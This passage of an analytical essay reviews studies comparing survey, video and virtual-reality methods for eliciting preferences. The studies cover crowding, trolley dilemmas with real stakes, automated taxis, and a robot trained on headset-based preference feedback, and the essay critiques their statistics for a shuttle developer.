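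A virtual scene can also supply facts that its designers have invented. In the road junction experiment, half of the students preferred the automated vehicles after reading about them. The share fell below 40% after the animation and rose to 70% after the headset. In the headset, the automated vehicles always stopped at a safe distance, whereas students who crossed against the lights in front of a human driver could learn that they had caused an accident. This gave them good reason to prefer the automated vehicles, but only because the researchers had programmed those vehicles never to fail. People who have met a virtual shuttle that never hits anyone may likewise accept a narrower margin than they would from a real one. The order of the experiment may also have affected the students' answers, because the headset always came last, after they had already considered the question twice.

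Sometimes the formats produce contradictory results. In *Weighting waiting*, a computer survey suggested that drivers find waiting on a motorway ramp 1.6 to 1.7 times as onerous as delay on the motorway itself, but a driving simulator suggested that delay on the motorway was worse. Possible explanations include the order in which drivers met the delays in the simulator and survey respondents' awareness of public opinion about ramps. The comparison doesn't show which method is more accurate.

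### Feelings on a virtual subway

Researchers can also ask the same people both to imagine a situation and to experience a virtual version of it. Sadeghi, Daziano and colleagues (2023) did this with 41 people at Cornell University in *Crowding and Perceived Travel Time in Public Transit*. In a survey, participants chose six times between a shorter, more crowded subway trip and a longer, emptier one. In a headset, they took five trips of 60 to 80 seconds with different numbers of virtual passengers, rated how pleasant each trip was and estimated how long it had lasted. About half took the survey first.

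The people whose survey choices showed the strongest dislike of crowding also felt worst on the crowded virtual trips. This is encouraging for ordinary surveys because it suggests that people can predict some of their feelings from a simple diagram of a subway car. In the headset, each step up in crowding also made a trip seem longer, by about 2.6% of its actual length, but people who showed this effect more strongly did not avoid crowds more in the survey.

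Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that surveys may miss such distortions. That is plausible, since people can hardly correct for an error they don't know they make. But the lack of a correlation is weak evidence, because the researchers estimated how much crowding distorted each person's sense of time from only five trips. The participants also made no choices in the headset, so the experiment can't show whether feeling that a trip was longer would have changed which train they took.

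Hörcher, Graham and Anderson (2017), in *Crowding cost estimation with large scale smart card and vehicle location data*, inferred from metro passengers' actual routes that each extra passenger per square metre adds the equivalent of about 12% of uncrowded travel time to the burden of a trip. They suggest that stated choice surveys may exaggerate how much people mind crowding. If so, a headset that made crowds feel more oppressive could push survey answers further from real behaviour.

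*The Use of Virtual Reality to Alter Physical Activity*, a review, describes one study in which pedestrians accepted similar gaps between cars in virtual reality and on a real street, but waited longer before crossing in virtual reality. In another study, pedestrians took more risks when crossing in virtual reality. A developer who asks people in a headset how much room the shuttle should leave can't assume that they judge the gap as they would on a real street.

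### Fewer anomalies as indirect evidence

Some researchers look for signs of validity within the hypothetical answers themselves. Bateman and colleagues examined how much more people value avoiding a loss than making an equal gain. Students who saw only numbers valued each hectare of nature reserve at 93p if they stood to lose it and 22p if they stood to gain it. Students who saw only fly-throughs valued it at 49p and 15p. The gap was therefore about half as large with fly-throughs, at 35p compared with 71p. Students who saw both numbers and fly-throughs had a gap of 39p. Bateman and colleagues suggest that people rely less on avoiding losses as a rule of thumb once they can see the land.

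The statistical evidence that the gap between losses and gains narrowed is good, but the values for gains fell as well. Losses counted 4.2 times as much as gains with numbers and 3.4 times as much with fly-throughs, though these ratios are rough because the values for gains are imprecise. If the fly-throughs had only made every hectare seem worth a third less, the gap would still have narrowed by about two-thirds as much. A reserve may look less important from the air because people can't see what lives in it.

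Researchers can make a reasonable case for treating fewer anomalies as evidence of validity. If difficulty understanding a question makes people's answers both anomalous and far from their real choices, a clearer format should reduce both problems. Where real choices are impossible, researchers also have little other evidence.

This argument is stronger for some anomalies than for others. In the beach survey, respondents favoured options towards the left of the card, and the videos weakened this tendency. People's views of a seawall should not depend on where it appears on a card, so this is an improvement whatever they would really choose. The gap between gains and losses is less clearly a mistake, because it also appears when the stakes are real. In well-known experiments, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted roughly twice as much to part with it as others would pay for one.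 A survey that removed the gap entirely could therefore be worse at predicting real behaviour.

The results can also change with the analysis. Phillips and Marsh (2015), in *Virtual Reality and Scope Sensitivity in a Choice Experiment About Coastal Erosion*, analysed an earlier sample of 822 people from the beach survey and found that videos made people more sensitive to the length of a restored dune but had no significant effect on the preference for options on the left. Matthews and colleagues, with a larger sample and a different model, found the reverse. Researchers who want to use anomalies as evidence should decide beforehand which ones count, because otherwise they can report only those that shrank.

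Even a reliable reduction in anomalies is little evidence of a reduction in hypothetical bias, which has a different cause. Chung's hypothetical donors responded to the size of the programme, yet still greatly overstated what they would give. People in a virtual shuttle might notice every extra metre of margin and ignore the order of the options, yet still choose hard braking because they give up nothing by being generous.

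Phillips and Marsh themselves say that comparing people's answers with their real choices would be a better test. They suggest asking people, with and without virtual reality, which site they would visit, and then checking where they actually go.

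## Moral choices in text, in virtual reality and with real consequences

Psychologists can't study moral decisions through real sales, as Fang and colleagues did with yogurt, but they can give those decisions real consequences on a small scale. They have let people earn money by causing a stranger pain, and they have staged famous thought experiments with real mice, cash and electric shocks. Other researchers have put the same thought experiments into virtual reality. People choose differently in both settings than they do on paper, but their virtual choices aren't necessarily closer to their real ones.

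### Money against another person's pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each at the start of a 20-round experiment. A second participant, who was secretly working for the researchers, sat in a nearby room and was supposed to receive a painful electric shock in every round. The decider could pay up to £1 per round to weaken the shock, and paying the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, a random draw multiplied the remaining money by up to ten, so a decider who kept everything could receive up to £200. The deciders had met the other person and felt a mild shock themselves. After each choice, they watched the person's hand react on a video they believed was live.

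The deciders kept £12.52 on average, and every one of them kept something. Another 26 people, who only read a short description, said they would keep £1.53 on average.

Part of this gap may come from the wording of the written question. It asked whether people would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it, while people making the real decision could compromise in every round. Someone who would have paid 40p a round for weaker shocks in the real experiment had no obvious way to say so in the written one. The published average and standard deviation for the written group are almost exactly what you get if two people kept the full £20 and the other 24 kept nothing.

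Most people also guess the direction of the bias wrong. FeldmanHall and colleagues asked 88 other people how participants would behave, and 74% expected them to inflict less harm when the shocks were real. A developer therefore can't correct hypothetical answers by asking respondents how their real choices would differ.

FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three richer hypothetical versions. One group read a longer description, and another worked through all 20 rounds on a computer. A third did everything the real deciders had done, including meeting the other person and feeling the sample shock, except that the money and the later shocks were imaginary and a blue screen replaced the video. The amount people kept rose with each step, and in the last version it did not differ significantly from the real amount. That comparison involved only 35 people. But if the amounts varied about equally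 within the two groups, the data rule out a remaining difference of more than about £3.50, so the last version closed at least two-thirds of the £11 gap.

This is the best evidence that answers to a hypothetical question can come close to real behaviour, which is what advocates of virtual reality hope for. It has two weaknesses. First, the computer versions also let people compromise, so the extra context may explain only part of the result. Second, the two groups could have reached the same average for different reasons. People making the real decision presumably kept money because they wanted it, whereas people playing with imaginary money may have kept it because they knew nobody would get hurt.

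The context also included a shock to the wrist, which a headset can't deliver, though it can show a stranger in a chair. For the shuttle, the closest equivalent is to let respondents ride through one hard stop and then ask them hypothetical questions, with or without a headset.

### Trolley problems with real victims

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can save them by pulling a switch that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people would pull the switch but not push the man. Researchers call the choice that minimises total harm "utilitarian" and the refusal to harm the one person "deontological", after two traditions in ethics.

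In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) brought students in Ghent one at a time into a room with two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never shocked any mice, but the students learned this only afterwards. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button. Of 83 others who read a description of the same situation, 66% said they would.

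The difference is statistically significant, but the two groups also differed in other ways. Those who read the description had just judged ten other dilemmas, while those who faced the cages had done so one or two weeks earlier. Many of the students who faced the cages also doubted that the shock was real. Asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, they gave an average of 55%. Leaving out the most sceptical students didn't change the results.

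Real stakes made people more willing to redirect harm in Ghent, but an earlier experiment had found the opposite. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford cite this experiment, their own, which involved meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Participants could click a switch so that one child lost a meal instead of five. In the real version, 80% of British and 49% of Chinese participants clicked. In the hypothetical version, 91% and 73% said they would.

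In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) argue that the two situations are too different for the results to contradict each other. The children were on another continent, would lose a meal weeks later, and would never have been offered the meals without the experiment. The mice were in the room and faced pain within seconds. This explanation is reasonable but untested. Until someone tests it, a developer can't predict which way hypothetical answers to a new moral question will be wrong.

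Bostyn and colleagues later replaced the mice with people. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies in which 794 participants decided whether a painful shock would go to two volunteers or to a third volunteer instead. This time the shocks were real. Bostyn writes in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* that to choose the third person, participants had to walk up to that person, look them in the eyes and press a button on their shoulder.

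One of the studies varied how physically close participants were to the people they might hurt, and this had no significant effect on their choices. This weakens the case for headsets, which simulate closeness to the victim well. Participants also faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to share the pain fairly. A shuttle passenger might similarly accept one hard stop but object to a fourth in a row, and a reward model trained on isolated pairs of clips would not capture that objection.

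### Do hypothetical answers predict what a person will do?

In the mouse experiment, the survey did not seem to identify which people were more willing to redirect harm, something a survey can do even when it gets the overall share wrong. Students' answers to the ten written dilemmas predicted what they said about hypothetical mice but did not significantly predict what they did when facing real cages.

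However, one significant result and one non-significant result can be statistically compatible. Evans and Brandt (2019) compared the two associations directly and found no significant difference between them. Bostyn and Roets accept this and say that their experiment was much too small for such a comparison.

Later results are a little more favourable to surveys. In the experiments with human volunteers, people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted their real choices, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) used trolley problems with money at stake instead of lives. Each of 301 participants decided which other participants would lose a $1 bonus, knowing their own bonus was safe. The same people had answered life-and-death trolley problems four to five years earlier, and those who had consistently minimised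 harm in them were more likely to do so again with the bonuses.

*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review, calls the evidence on whether hypothetical answers predict real acts mixed, and notes that many studies recorded only one of each per person. Weak correlations are partly to be expected in such studies, because a single answer or act is a noisy measure of a person, and noise in either would hide a connection even if people's underlying preferences were the same in both settings.

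The largest gap in all these experiments appeared when the deciders' own money was at stake. In Cambridge, real deciders kept eight times as much as people said they would. In the trolley experiments, where deciders had nothing to gain, the shares differed by 11 to 24 percentage points. This comparison is rough because the measures differ, but it suggests that self-interest causes much of the bias. If so, a bystander's view of how the shuttle should brake may be more trustworthy than a passenger's promise to put up with the jolts.

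### Trolley problems in virtual reality

Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, reviewed 29 papers and found a general trend towards utilitarian choices. The best-known results come from Patil and colleagues (2014), who gave 40 people trolley problems in both text and virtual reality, and from Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), who built a virtual footbridge for *Virtual Morality*. Francis and colleagues ran further footbridge experiments in 2017 and 2019. Niforatos and colleagues (2020) compared virtual reality with paper. The table gives the review's figures for the share of utilitarian choices.

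| Experiment | Dilemma | People | Text | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues, 2014 | Trolley | 40 | 76% | 95% |
| Niforatos and colleagues, 2020 | Trolley | 60 across two dilemmas | 77% | 82% |
| Francis and colleagues, 2016, first study | Footbridge | 40 | 20% | 70% |
| Francis and colleagues, 2016, second study | Footbridge | 62 | 10% | 63% |
| Francis and colleagues, 2017, first study | Footbridge | 40 | 41% | 54% |
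| Francis and colleagues, 2019 | Footbridge | 48 | 13% | 71% |

The last row combines people who had drunk a lot of alcohol, a little or a placebo, because drinking made no significant difference.

All the differences are in the same direction, and most of those for the footbridge are much larger than the differences in the yogurt and rainforest experiments. The exception is the 2017 result, a gap of 13 points among 40 people, which could easily be due to chance.

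The question often changed along with the format, though. Pucci and Gagliardi label Francis and colleagues' text condition "judgment" and the virtual one "action". Patil and colleagues, as quoted in the review, asked people in the text version whether it was "appropriate" to turn the trolley, whereas in virtual reality people had to turn it or not. People can do things they consider inappropriate, as Colman and colleagues saw with the children's meals. Participants judged it less acceptable to save five children by dragging a photo of one child into the path of the threat than by clicking a switch, but the shares who did each didn't differ significantly. Some of the 50-point gap on the virtual footbridge may therefore reflect the difference between judging and acting, which a written question about what people would do might also have revealed.

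Virtual reality could also encourage people to do something rather than nothing. People who have played video games expect to pull a lever when they see one. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises labelling "do something" as utilitarian and "do nothing" as deontological, because the labels assume a motive that nobody has measured. In a 2012 virtual reality experiment by Navarrete and colleagues, some of the 293 participants faced a trolley that would spare the five if they left the lever alone. In that group, 88.5% chose the utilitarian outcome by doing nothing, compared with 90.5% of those who had to pull the lever. An urge to pull levers can't explain why people chose the utilitarian outcome when it required doing nothing. But both figures were close to those from earlier large surveys, so the experiment doesn't show that virtual reality made people more utilitarian.

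Another popular explanation is stronger emotion, but the evidence conflicts. Navarrete and colleagues found that more aroused participants made fewer utilitarian choices, whereas Patil and colleagues found the opposite.

The equipment may matter too. In a 2011 pilot by Pan and Slater, people had to decide whether to move a gunman away from five visitors in an art gallery and towards one other visitor. When saving the five required an action, 89% of participants in a room with projected images chose to save them, compared with 67% of those at a desktop screen. Only 36 people took part in this comparison, so the difference is suggestive at best.

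### Closer to real choices, or only different from written ones?

Bostyn and colleagues take the mouse experiment as support for the virtual reality experiments, since people made more utilitarian choices in both of these more lifelike settings than in text. They also acknowledge that no research has established whether choices in virtual reality differ from written ones because virtual reality is more lifelike. No study since then appears to have given people the same dilemma in text, in virtual reality and with real consequences.

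Without that experiment, we can still work out when virtual reality would predict real choices better than text. In the first footbridge study, 20% of people chose to push on paper and 70% in virtual reality. The virtual figure is the better estimate only if more than 45%, the midpoint between the two, would push a real man off a real bridge. That is hard to believe, because a real man would struggle, the police would come, and hardly anyone would be sure that his body would stop the trolley.

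You could object that this is unfair, because the dilemma stipulates that pushing works and ignores the police. But a dilemma with those assumptions has no real counterpart, so "closer to real behaviour" doesn't mean much. The switch version is less far-fetched. On Patil and colleagues' figures, virtual reality would be closer than text to real behaviour if the real rate exceeded about 86%, which is possible.

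A format that always pushes answers in one direction can reduce hypothetical bias only when the bias runs in the other direction, and the bias ran in opposite directions in the two experiments with real consequences. Suppose a headset raised the share of people who redirect the harm. With the mice, a ten-point rise would have moved the hypothetical figure from 66% to 76%, closer to the real 84%. With the British participants and the orphanage meals, any rise would have moved the hypothetical figure of 91% further from the real 80%.

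More realistic scenarios don't always predict real judgements better. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, asked people whether someone should redirect a loss, and varied whether that person was directly involved or just watching. In a written story about a train, people were more inclined to say that an involved person should act than an onlooker. In a written story about a small game show, the pattern reversed. When the researchers actually staged the game show, with players' winnings at risk, people were again more inclined to say that the involved person should act. The outlandish train story therefore predicted this feature of real judgements better than the realistic game show story did.

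By contrast, FeldmanHall and colleagues found that each added layer of context brought answers closer to real behaviour. The results may differ because FeldmanHall and colleagues reproduced one situation more and more closely, including the room and the shock, while Gold and colleagues changed the story. If so, a virtual shuttle should copy the actual street, vehicle and braking as closely as possible, and a generic virtual road may be no better than a paragraph of text.

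### Automated vehicles

The best-known survey about machine ethics is the Moral Machine, an online game that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. It showed players drawings of a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups the car should kill. Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players mostly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

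The numbers are impressive, but the game asked about situations in which someone was certain to die, which a real vehicle would almost never face, and the answers had no consequences for the players. Some of the answers are also unusable as rules. A German ethics commission had already concluded in 2017 that automated vehicles must not choose victims by personal features such as age. It is more useful to ask about everyday trade-offs, such as the shuttle's choice between a jolt and an extra metre.

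In 2017 Sütfeld and colleagues had participants drive a virtual car towards two obstacles, each a person, animal or object, and choose which to hit. A simple model that gave each obstacle a single value predicted the choices well. Participants chose less consistently when they had one second to decide instead of four. In 2019 Faulhaber and colleagues used a similar task with virtual pedestrians of different ages and group sizes, and participants generally hit the smaller group.

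These results look much like those of written surveys. *How does the method change what we measure* (2019) directly compared text with virtual reality for traffic dilemmas and found that the method had little influence on people's moral decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the virtual footbridge, where the format seemed to change most people's answers. One possible reason is that choosing between two lanes is much the same task on paper as in a headset, while pushing a man in virtual reality is different from approving of it on paper.

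### Acting oneself and judging a machine

Even a perfect record of how people drive wouldn't settle how a machine should drive. A driver in an emergency has about a second to react, and Sütfeld and colleagues' results suggest that some of what drivers do in that second is noise. The shuttle's developer has months to decide how it should respond, so there is no reason to reproduce a panicked swerve in software just because people swerve that way.

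Drivers also have reasons that the machine lacks, since they want to live, fear prosecution and would have to remember what they did. In 2016 Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approved of automated vehicles that would sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians, but would rather ride in one that protected its passengers. Neither preference is a mistake, because the first is about the rule everyone should follow and the second is about what to buy. Answers to a study question such as "What would you do?" may mix the two.

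In the experiments with real stakes, someone who kept £12.52 while a stranger received shocks may still think they should have given up the money. As with a selfish shuttle passenger, the real choice isn't necessarily the better guide to what a machine ought to do. Colman and colleagues similarly argue that moral judgements are worth studying in themselves, whether or not they match behaviour.

Judgements about machines may also be subject to hypothetical bias. The game show experiment asked what someone *should* do, and the answers still changed when the loss was real. A suitable benchmark for the shuttle would therefore be a judgement about a real event, such as what passengers and pedestrians think of a stop they have just witnessed. This would be much more suitable than what drivers do in the same position.

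A headset makes it harder to separate judging from acting, because it always gives the viewer a position within the scene. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) avoided virtual reality for this reason in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*. They wanted people to judge as impartial observers, and worried that someone who sees the scene as the driver or the pedestrian would take that person's side. They compared simple drawings with computer-animated videos, which showed each scene both from above the vehicle and from behind the pedestrian. They then asked 204 people, mostly students, to rate from 1 to 5 how relevant each of ten considerations was to what the vehicle should do.

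In scenes with little danger, people who watched the animation cared less about damage to the car than people who saw the drawings (3.11 versus 3.81) and slightly more about physical harm (3.77 versus 3.58). In dangerous scenes, they put more weight on whether the pedestrian was to blame (3.55 versus 3.12).

Gros and colleagues' results only partly fit their conclusion that animation makes people more utilitarian. Minimising harm doesn't require asking who is to blame, and people who watched the animation also gave more weight to the victim's social status. In the dangerous scenes, their average rating for damage to the car was higher than among people who saw drawings. The researchers also recruited the two groups about a year apart instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed to begin with.

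The finding that matters more for the shuttle is that half of the people who watched animations of the low-danger scenes recognised them as low-danger, compared with 60% of those who saw drawings. Movement seems to make harmless traffic look more threatening. Both of the shuttle's stops are safe, but in a moving scene more people might mistake the gentle one for a near miss and ask for hard braking that isn't needed to prevent an accident.

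Being inside the scene also has advantages, because an observer doesn't feel the jolt or the fright. If residents try both roles in a headset before deciding, researchers should vary which role comes last. If the answers depend on the order, that would suggest people are still siding with one of the roles.

### Automated taxis in Newcastle

In *A stated choice experiment to estimate preference for fully automated taxis*, Yin and Cherchi asked people about using a machine instead of judging one. The 156 participants, from the north-east of England, chose eight times in 2022 between an ordinary taxi and one with no driver or steering wheel. They answered online first. About a week later, they made the same kind of choice in a headset, standing at a virtual taxi rank on a street they knew, where other customers queued and both kinds of taxi came and went.

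People's choices were about as consistent in the headset as online, since the scale parameter was about the same in both formats, but the headset did change some preferences. In the headset, people would pay £18.00 to avoid an hour of waiting, compared with £14.60 online, and £1.20 for a taxi with good reviews, compared with £0.72. Yin and Cherchi suggest that people value waiting time more realistically when they can see the queue. If so, online surveys understate the value of waiting time, which would fit the pattern in other transport research.

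Respondents had rated statements about whether they trusted automated taxis, thought them safe, and believed people important to them would approve. Of these three attitudes, only trust significantly predicted who chose the automated taxi online, while only perceived safety and social approval did so in the headset.

As with the mice, that pattern alone doesn't show that the formats differ. If we treat the published estimates as independent, we can use them to check roughly whether they do.

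| Attitude | Effect online | Effect in the headset | Difference divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1.40 | 0.34 | 2.5 |
| Perceived safety | 0.40 | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| Social approval | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.4 |

Only the change in trust is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that safety and social approval matter more in a headset is weak.

Yin and Cherchi attribute the change in trust to people in the headset seeing automated taxis operate around them, so they no longer had to trust the technology without seeing it work. But as at the virtual road junction, the vehicles drove well only because the researchers had programmed them to. A developer who relied on the headset answers would therefore underestimate how much distrust will keep people from using the taxis. The order could also have contributed to the change, because everyone had already thought about the choice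 online before using the headset.

Building the virtual street exposed weaknesses in the written survey. Surveys often list the method of payment as a feature of each taxi, but this seemed absurd at a virtual rank, because in reality people choose how to pay at the machine only after choosing a taxi. Telling people to imagine the same trip eight times felt equally odd once they were standing in the street. Yin and Cherchi moved the payment question and let people pick a new destination each time. A developer could find such flaws by testing a few people in a headset, and then correct an ordinary online survey.

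None of the participants later took a real automated taxi, so it is unclear which set of answers was more accurate. This is easier to find out now than it was in 2022, because driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. Researchers there could ask residents in both formats and then see who rides.

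## A robot trained on preferences given in virtual reality

In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) used people's answers to train a robot, which none of the experiments with yogurt, trolleys or taxis did. They used a headset and two kinds of video to show people a small wheeled robot driving past. They then trained a separate version of the robot on the answers from each format and compared how the versions drove. The version trained on headset answers kept slightly further away from people. But the experiment can't show that people would want this extra distance from a real robot, or even that the headset caused it.

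### How the researchers made the pairs

The robot, a simulated Turtlebot, had to cross an open space to a goal without hitting any boxes or a person standing nearby. The trade-off was much like the shuttle's, since a direct path is quicker but may pass closer to the person.

Researchers need two different paths through the same scene to ask people which they prefer. A trained robot of this kind always does the same thing in the same situation, so it would produce two identical clips. The researchers solved this with a method from an earlier paper, *EnQuery* (de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz, 2024). They trained four driving policies, which are rules that turn what the robot senses into a speed and a turn. Training gave all four the same rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, but penalised them for moving alike in the same situation. The penalty weakened near the goal, so the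 paths could spread out along the way and still end in the same place.

Two of the four policies then drove through the same scene, which produced one pair. The researchers discarded paths that hit something or crossed themselves, and collected 500 pairs. Both paths in a pair had the same boxes, person, start and goal, so only the driving differed. *EnQuery* argues that this should make people's answers more repeatable, but it didn't test this on people. Its answers came from a program that always chose the path with more room.

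The later experiment had 31 participants, mostly young men. Each judged 25 pairs, drawn at random from the 500, in all three formats, with the formats in random order. This gave 775 comparisons per format and 2,325 in total. In the headset, participants stood where the simulated person stood. The first-person video showed the robot from the same spot, but on a monitor. The top-down video showed the whole scene from above, with a wooden mannequin marking the person. In every format, participants watched the two paths one after the other, without replays, before they could choose.

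### From choices to driving

The researchers fitted a separate reward model to the answers from each format. Each model is a neural network that uses the robot's movement, its distance to obstacles, and the positions of the goal and the person to score every step of a path. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit each path's total score to people's choices. The network never receives the images, so the headset can influence the robot only through 775 answers of "A" or "B".

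A robot trained on these scores alone might never learn to reach its goal. The researchers therefore mixed them with the ordinary task reward, which covers things like arriving, saving time and avoiding collisions:

**Reward = 0.2 × preference score + 0.8 × task reward**

The preference score can have a substantial effect on the robot's total reward despite its weight of 0.2, because the robot collects it at every step and the reward for reaching the goal only once. The score ranges from −1 to 1, so over a typical run of 50 steps it can add or subtract up to 10 points after weighting, before any discounting of later rewards. Reaching the goal is worth up to 16 points. De Heuvel and colleagues chose 0.2 by trial and error because it kept training stable. With the same answers from people, a different weight could have led the robot to keep a different distance, so its final distance isn't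 a direct measure of how much room they asked for.

They also trained a baseline robot on the task reward alone, then ran all four robots through 1,000 randomly generated scenes.

### How the robots drove

Participants felt more confident in their judgements with the headset than with either kind of video, and found it more natural and more fun. About 91% ranked it first when asked which format they would want to use. They also reported a clearer sense of space than with first-person video, but not significantly clearer than with the view from above.

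The table shows how the robots drove. "Area under the path" is smaller when the robot drives more directly.

| Training answers | Closest distance to the person | Path length | Travel time | Area under the path | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 1.33 m | 4.9 m | 9.6 s | 2.2 m² | 5.8% |
| First-person video | 1.28 m | 5.4 m | 11.0 s | 3.4 m² | 4.9% |
| Top-down video | 1.20 m | 4.9 m | 9.7 s | 1.8 m² | 5.8% |
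| None (baseline) | 1.25 m | 4.9 m | 9.8 s | 2.1 m² | 5.2% |

De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that the robot trained on headset preferences best balanced efficiency and safety. It left the most room without taking longer, but it also tied for the most collisions, while the robot trained on first-person video had the fewest. Their collision rates differed by 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1 point if the runs are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

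Collisions are also a poor test of the human answers. The researchers removed every path with a collision before anyone saw the pairs, so participants could never reject one. The robots had to learn to avoid collisions mainly from the task reward, which was the same for all of them.

The distances may partly reflect chance in training. Reinforcement learning involves randomness, so training twice on the same answers can produce robots that drive differently. De Heuvel and colleagues report one robot per format. Averaging over 1,000 runs gives a fairly precise figure for each robot, but it doesn't show whether retraining the headset robot would give 1.33 m again or something closer to 1.25 m.

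The largest gap, 13 cm between the headset and top-down robots, also combines two changes. The headset surrounded participants with the scene and put them in the position of the person the robot was passing. Someone looking down at a mannequin is more like an impartial observer, and may care less about the mannequin's comfort. First-person video had the same viewpoint as the headset, so the smaller gap of 5 cm between those two is a better measure of the effect of immersion.

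The robots also seem not to have simply copied people's preferences. When participants chose differently in the headset and on a screen, they tended to prefer shorter, more direct paths on the screen, and sometimes paths closer to the person. Yet the robot trained on choices from first-person video took the longest and least direct paths of all, when it should have driven more directly than the robot trained on choices made in the headset.

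The reward formula may be partly responsible. If a reward model gives most steps a positive score, the robot gets a higher total reward by taking longer, whether or not anyone likes long paths. Randomness in training could also explain the result. In either case, a developer who saw only the finished robot would draw the wrong conclusion about how first-person video affects preferences. A shuttle developer should therefore compare people's answers directly, and check how well each reward model predicts answers it wasn't trained on, before looking at how the shuttle drives.

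### What 69% agreement means

Participants' choices in the headset matched their choices from top-down video 69.2% of the time and their choices from first-person video 68.6% of the time. Their choices from the two kinds of video matched each other 67.0% of the time. De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change between formats and advise developers to use the same format throughout. The advice is prudent, but the conclusion doesn't follow from these figures.

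Nobody judged the same pair twice in the same format, so there is no way to know how often people would have contradicted themselves anyway. Suppose the format makes no difference, and a person picks the path they favour with probability p each time. Two independent answers match if both go to the favoured path or both go to the other one:

**Agreement = p² + (1 − p)²**

This gives 69% when p is about 81%. People who pick their favoured path four times out of five would produce this level of agreement even if the headset had no effect on their preferences. So would people who had a firm preference on 38% of the pairs and guessed on the rest. That doesn't seem far-fetched, because the researchers drew the pairs at random and participants couldn't replay them. At the other extreme, people might be perfectly consistent within each format, and the change of format might reverse about 31% of their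 preferences. The agreement rates are consistent with either explanation, or a mixture of the two.

Results from the two kinds of video agreed with each other slightly less than either agreed with results from the headset, whereas an effect specific to the headset would be expected to make them agree more. The rates have standard errors of about two percentage points, though, so the differences mean little.

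With three formats, it is possible to take the calculation one step further. Assume that people's preferences are the same in every format and equally strong for every pair, and that only the noise differs. For any two formats with probabilities p₁ and p₂:

**2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)**

The three agreement rates give three such equations. Solving them suggests that people picked the path they favoured 82% of the time in the headset, 80% with top-down video and 79% with first-person video. These differences are far too small to rule out chance, so although participants felt more confident when using the headset, they were not detectably more consistent. They may have felt more confident because the headset was more enjoyable.

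De Heuvel and colleagues also point to large differences between participants in how often their answers matched. With so few pairs, chance would produce much of this variation. If everyone had the same 69% chance of giving matching answers, individual rates would still have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points after 25 pairs. The observed standard deviation was 9.6 points for the headset and top-down video, which is close to what chance would produce. It was 14.2 points for the two kinds of video, which is more than chance would normally produce, so participants probably did differ there, either in how carefully they answered or in how much the camera angle affected them.

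The best evidence that the format changed people's preferences is that, when their choices differed between formats, they tended to choose the longer path in one format. If people were equally careless in every format, their slips would roughly cancel out. De Heuvel and colleagues didn't test this pattern for statistical significance because they hadn't controlled how the two paths in a pair differed.

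Even a statistically solid pattern could come from noise if one format is noisier than the other. Suppose everyone prefers the path that leaves more room, and picks it 82% of the time in the headset and 79% of the time on a screen. When the two answers differ, the headset answer will be the roomier path in about 55% of cases. People would seem to want more room when wearing the headset, when in fact they had only made fewer mistakes. Repeating a few pairs within each format would have shown how noisy each format was.

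### Would people want the same from a real robot?

Participants in the experiment encountered only a virtual robot, which couldn't bump into them. A distance of 1.33 m is an improvement only if people want about that much room around a physical robot. Studies comparing people's reactions to physical and virtual robots give some reason to doubt that they do.

*Comparing Human-Robot Proxemics between Virtual Reality and the Real World* (Li, van Almkerk and colleagues, 2019) measured how close people wanted to be to a physical robot and to its copy in virtual reality. Participants preferred to be closer to the physical robot and found the virtual one more discomforting. If the same is true of the Turtlebot, people in a headset ask for more room than they would want around the physical robot. The headset robot's extra 8 cm over the baseline would then be an error introduced by virtual reality.

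Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023), in *Virtual reality check*, found a similar difference at first, but it seemed to fade. Thirty people followed a robot guide around a small art gallery with five paintings, ten in a real room, ten in a headset and ten on a screen with a gamepad. On the way to the first painting, people stayed an average of 0.74 m from the real robot and 0.98 m from the robot in the headset. This 24 cm difference is larger than any difference between de Heuvel and colleagues' robots, but by the fifth painting it had shrunk to 1 cm.

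People may be wary of a virtual robot until they get used to it. If so, a developer could let people practise in the headset and discard their earliest answers. But with ten people per group, the estimate for the fifth painting is too rough to rule out a difference of more than 20 cm in either direction.

The screen group started out 1.98 m from the robot, but this distance seems to have reflected how well people could steer more than how cautious they were. People who had never used a gamepad stayed 2.24 m away, compared with 1.58 m for those who had.

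Physical robots can distort the measurement too. *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling* (2024) describes an experiment in which people stopped an approaching robot once it was close enough. The virtual robot stopped almost immediately, but the physical one took a second to respond to a hand gesture. At half a metre per second, that delay alone would bring it 50 cm closer than the person wanted, so the measured distance can understate how much space people prefer.

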